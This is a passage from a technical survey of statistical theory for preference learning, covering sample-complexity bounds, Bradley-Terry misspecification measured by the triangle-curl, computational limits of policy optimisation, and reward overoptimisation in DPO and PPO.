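For general model classes, theorems replace the dimension $d$ by the logarithm of the number of models in the class. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of this number is about $7.8\times10^{10}$. The table puts this into the basic rate $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$, leaving out constants, coverage and the curvature factor, all of which can only make matters worse:

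| Trained part | Complexity | Bound at 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of a reward model, 4,096 features | 4,096 | 0.20 | 410,000 |
| Adapter with 10 million weights | $1.1\times10^8$ | 33 | 11 billion |
| All 7 billion weights | $7.8\times10^{10}$ | 880 | 7.8 trillion |

When rewards range from 0 to 1, a bound of 33 or 880 gives no information. Only the first row could describe a real project, and even there a theorem that requires coverage of every feature direction needs at least 420 million comparisons. Yet developers improve models of this size with fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so counting parameters greatly overstates the difficulty. The general theorems are still useful for showing how the bounds depend on coverage, but not for estimating how much data to collect.

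A better measure of complexity counts only the directions in which the data vary appreciably. In the proof of the regression theorem, the dimension enters through the sum of the quadratic forms $\Delta\phi_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\phi_i$. With a ridge term $\lambda$, the sum is $n$ times the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda},$$

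where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ counts as nearly one dimension and an eigenvalue far below it as almost none. The squared regression error is then of order $d_\lambda/(\gamma^2n)+\lambda F^2$.

Suppose the eigenvalues are $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19$ and so on, with $F=1$ and ignoring $\gamma$. With 100,000 comparisons, the best ridge term is about 0.0004, the effective dimension is 79 even if the network has billions of weights, and the weighted error is about 0.034. As $n$ grows, the best ridge term shrinks and more directions add to the effective dimension, so the error falls as $n^{-1/3}$ instead of the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for a fixed dimension. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. The exponent depends on the spectrum of the features, so there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow the $n^{-1/2}$ rate exactly.

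The effective dimension does not help with coverage. A unit vector in a direction that never varies in the data has feature coverage $1/\sqrt\lambda$, about 50 in this example. Multiplying this by the error of 0.034 gives 1.7, so the bound is again vacuous. A network can therefore generalise well on pairs like those in the data without any guarantee about responses that differ in ways the data do not cover.

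Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the training error of linearised fine-tuning in terms of the eigenvalues of the NTK, and they report a strong correlation between these eigenvalues and LoRA's performance. Because the bound covers only training error, it gives no sample complexity. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a sufficiently large rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged. Within the linear regime, training fewer weights therefore changes the result little, which is further evidence that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity.

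### Preferences that no reward can explain

More capacity and more data reduce all the errors discussed so far. They do not help if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how wrong it is. Let $\eta(x,y,y')$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let

$$f^*(x,y,y')=\log\frac{\eta(x,y,y')}{1-\eta(x,y,y')}$$

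be the log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $f^*$ is a difference of two rewards, so its values around any three responses sum to zero. The triangle-curl is the average squared violation of this rule,

$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\big[(f^*_{12}+f^*_{23}+f^*_{31})^2\big],$$

where $f^*_{ij}$ is the log-odds of the $i$-th response against the $j$-th, for three responses drawn independently from the distribution that generates the data. Wills and colleagues prove that $\mathcal I=0$ exactly when some reward function explains the preferences.

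Cycles are the clearest violation, and can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses as a, b, c, another third as b, c, a, and the rest as c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the three responses are equally common in the data, the triangle-curl is 0.96. The best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so DPO returns the reference policy even with unlimited data. The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, while a model without the Bradley-Terry restriction would predict each majority correctly.

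Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they form a consistent ranking. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer a to c. The model combines the first two odds of 2 to 1 into odds of 4 to 1, which requires 80% to prefer a to c. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the fit gives about 61% for the neighbouring pairs and 72% for the outer pair. If the data rarely compared a with c, the fit would give 67% for each neighbouring pair and 80% for the outer pair. The learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose to label, even with unlimited data. In the linear theory, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the data determine the true parameter.

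The main theorem concerns the excess risk, which is the expected logistic loss minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach. For a class of scores $s$ with differences $\Delta_s$, the smallest excess risk satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I\;\le\;\inf_s\big[L(\Delta_s)-L^*\big]\;\le\;\frac18\inf_s\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I.$$

Here $s^*(x,y)$ is the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response. The lower bound requires all true and fitted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

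The upper and lower bounds on the excess risk both follow from the mean squared distance from $f^*$ to the nearest difference of scores, which is $\mathcal I/3$. The excess risk is half this mean squared distance times the curvature of the logistic loss, which lies between $\delta(1-\delta)$ and $1/4$. This argument increases the constant in the published lower bound from $\delta^2$ to $\delta(1-\delta)$. In the cyclic example, the true excess risk is 0.038 and the upper bound is 0.040. The larger constant raises the lower bound from 0.018 to 0.036.

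The term with $\Delta_{s^*}$ measures whether the class can represent the best score. It contains the error from frozen features or a restricted policy class, the problem that Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee examine in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026). For ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, Wills and colleagues show that this term is at most of order

$$(L_0N_0)^{-4h/D},$$

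where depth and width grow roughly in proportion to $L_0$ and $N_0$, the number $h\le1$ measures the smoothness of $s^*$, and $D$ is the dimension of the vectors that represent a prompt and a response. For $D=10$ and $h=1$, halving the term requires increasing $L_0N_0$ by a factor of 5.7. For $D=4{,}096$ the factor is $2^{1024}$. The theorem shows that enough capacity removes this error, but the rate says nothing about networks of realistic size.

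With $n$ comparisons and scores clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, two sampling terms join the bound:

$$8\,\mathfrak R_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the class can fit random signs, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the bound fails. The terms containing $\mathfrak R_n$ and $\alpha$ vanish as $n$ grows, but the triangle-curl term does not depend on $n$ or on the network.

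The result avoids the exponential dependence on the reward range because it bounds the logistic loss, not the rewards. It also has no coverage coefficient, because the policy is evaluated on pairs like those in the data. Its guarantee is correspondingly modest. Wills and colleagues translate it into preference accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess risk. For a linear score with $F=B=1$ and no misspecification, 100,000 comparisons guarantee an accuracy within 30 percentage points of the best possible at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 3 points would take 10,000 times as many. Higher accuracy also does not imply better responses, because the probabilities of both responses can fall while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

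A positive triangle-curl also undermines the suboptimality gap, which most of the theory uses to define success. The gap compares expected true rewards, and if no reward explains the preferences, it is unclear what a policy's true reward is. How serious this is in practice depends on the size of $\mathcal I$ in real preference data, and Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work. Their theory also excludes pairs on which all annotators agree, because the log-odds for those pairs are infinite.

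### The cost of exact optimisation

The theorems on the two-stage method assume that a developer can find the best policy for a fitted reward. Foster and colleagues study how much computation finding that policy can take for linear softmax policies. In their setting, the learner can request a numerical reward for any response and draw responses from the reference policy or any policy in the class. Offline learning is the special case in which all scored responses come from the reference policy.

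Their lower bound involves the largest density ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, $C_\infty(\pi^*_\beta)$. For rewards of range 1, any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_\infty(\pi^*_\beta)\big\}.$$

In the hard case, the reference policy almost never produces the one excellent response. A learner can sample from the reference policy until this response appears, which takes about $C_\infty$ attempts. It can also try other policies in the class, but these rarely produce the response unless their parameter points in nearly the right direction, and the number of directions to search grows exponentially with $d$.

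For typical settings, the bound is modest. With 4,096 features, it peaks at about 3,000 samples, ignoring constants, when $\beta=1/16$. It becomes impractically large only when the dimension is much larger and $\beta$ is smaller. However, PPO does face the difficulty behind the bound, because it can reinforce a response only after sampling it. Even if a fitted reward correctly rates a rare response as excellent, the trained policy may never produce that response.

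Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows polynomially with $C_\infty$. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only for pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered by the pairs already scored. This keeps the number of labels small, and drawing extra responses takes fewer resources than labelling them. The algorithm then alternates between fitting a reward and scoring new responses from an improved policy. To generate a response, it draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that grows with its fitted reward. Where the features are poorly covered, it treats the reward difference as zero, a precaution similar to pessimism.

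The sample bound is polynomial but can still be too large to be practical. With $d=100$, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and rewards of range 1, it is about a million reward requests and $10^{14}\,C_\infty$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even after training, each response takes about $C_\infty$ draws from the reference policy. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores with linear softmax policies and returns one can combine a small number of labels with polynomial computation. On this account, some of the computation has to happen when the model generates its responses.

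Offline DPO avoids the search during training, because its loss for a linear softmax policy is convex and involves only the responses in the data. Generating responses from the trained policy can still be hard. A linear softmax policy over whole responses specifies probabilities only up to a normalising sum, and Foster and colleagues note that it may have no explicit form that generates one token at a time. Rejection sampling from the reference policy can take up to $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, or about 22,000 for a fitted reward of range $R=1$ at $\beta=0.1$. An ordinary language model generates token by token with little computation, but its DPO loss is non-convex even if only the last layer is trained. The linear theory assumes a convex loss and leaves out the computation needed for sampling, but no practical model has both a convex loss and fast sampling in general.

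### Overoptimisation in theory and in experiments

The best-known failure of preference training is overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training increased the learned reward. Barla and colleagues cite several studies that found a similar pattern in DPO. The responses stopped improving even as the training loss kept falling, and the model sometimes ended up worse than when training began.

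Estimation error in a linear reward is not enough to produce this curve. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution. The policy trained on a fitted parameter $\hat\omega$ then has normally distributed features with mean $\hat\omega/\beta$, and its KL divergence from the reference is $\|\hat\omega\|^2/(2\beta^2)$. If the reference policy has reward 0 on average, the true reward is

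$$\frac{\omega^{*\top}\hat\omega}{\beta}=\|\omega^*\|\cos(\omega^*,\hat\omega)\,\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

A bad fit lowers the cosine between the estimated reward parameter and $\omega^*$. This makes the curve of true reward against KL divergence less steep, but the curve never turns down. If the estimation error is as long as $\omega^*$ and perpendicular to it, the policy still achieves 71% of the reward attainable at the same KL divergence. The gain measured by the learned reward is then twice the true gain, so overestimation alone does not imply that further training does harm.

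A rise followed by a fall requires errors that differ between responses. One cause of such errors is uneven coverage. In Huang and colleagues' example with one safe and two rare responses, the gap first shrinks and then grows as $\beta$ falls. The other cause is a nonlinear reward, because a trend in the data then stops holding outside the data.

These two causes have different remedies. If the errors come from too few labels on rare responses, more comparisons from the same source should raise the peak and move it to a larger KL divergence. If they come from extrapolation, more of the same comparisons would change little, and only labels on new kinds of responses would help. Telling the two causes apart requires repeating the training with different amounts of data, because a single curve could result from either.

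A network with billions of weights trained on 100,000 comparisons can usually rank every training pair correctly. In the linearised model, this is possible whenever the gradient differences are linearly independent. The DPO loss then has no minimum, and the fitted reward differences keep growing during training, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps for a single comparison. The trained policy therefore depends on when training stops, which an analysis that assumes exact optimisation doesn't capture. This agrees with the summarisation experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which DPO got worse with further passes over the data.

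The effect of $\beta$ in the same experiments agrees with only part of the theory. With good coverage, the linear theory predicts that the gap levels off at about $\sqrt{d/n}$ as $\beta$ shrinks, but DPO's win rate collapsed at the smaller $\beta$, even after a single pass. Poor coverage would explain the collapse, and $\chi$PO's much smaller decline supports this. However, linearisation also becomes less accurate at small $\beta$, and the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO. The experiment supports the prediction that weak regularisation is dangerous, but it doesn't confirm a particular rate.

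Testing a rate in $n$ is harder still. Suppose a policy trained on 10,000 comparisons falls 10 percentage points short of the best achievable win rate. With 100,000 comparisons, the shortfall would be 3.2 points at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ and 4.6 points at $n^{-1/3}$. Most of the standard errors that Huang and colleagues report are between 0.6 and 2.3 points, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. The best achievable win rate is also unknown and must be estimated from the same curve. Barla and colleagues' larger ensembles, in which each policy had fewer comparisons, gave weaker results on two models. This supports the claim that more data help, but many different exponents would fit these results.

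Developers often cannot measure coverage directly. When responses come from proprietary models, as some do in UltraFeedback, developers lack the output probabilities needed to calculate the density ratios in the bounds.

Experiments comparing PPO with DPO on large models also provide little evidence about the linear theory, which predicts that the two methods return the same policy when they share features. In the linearised regime, the features of a reward model are the gradients of its score, while those of DPO are the gradients of the policy's log-probability. These generally differ, even if both networks start from the same pretrained weights. When the features differ or cannot represent the reward, either method can do better, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs linear examples of both outcomes. If PPO does better in an experiment, the cause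 could be better features in the reward model, the use of new samples, or better tuning. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give both methods the same features and the same preference comparisons, then vary the number of comparisons.
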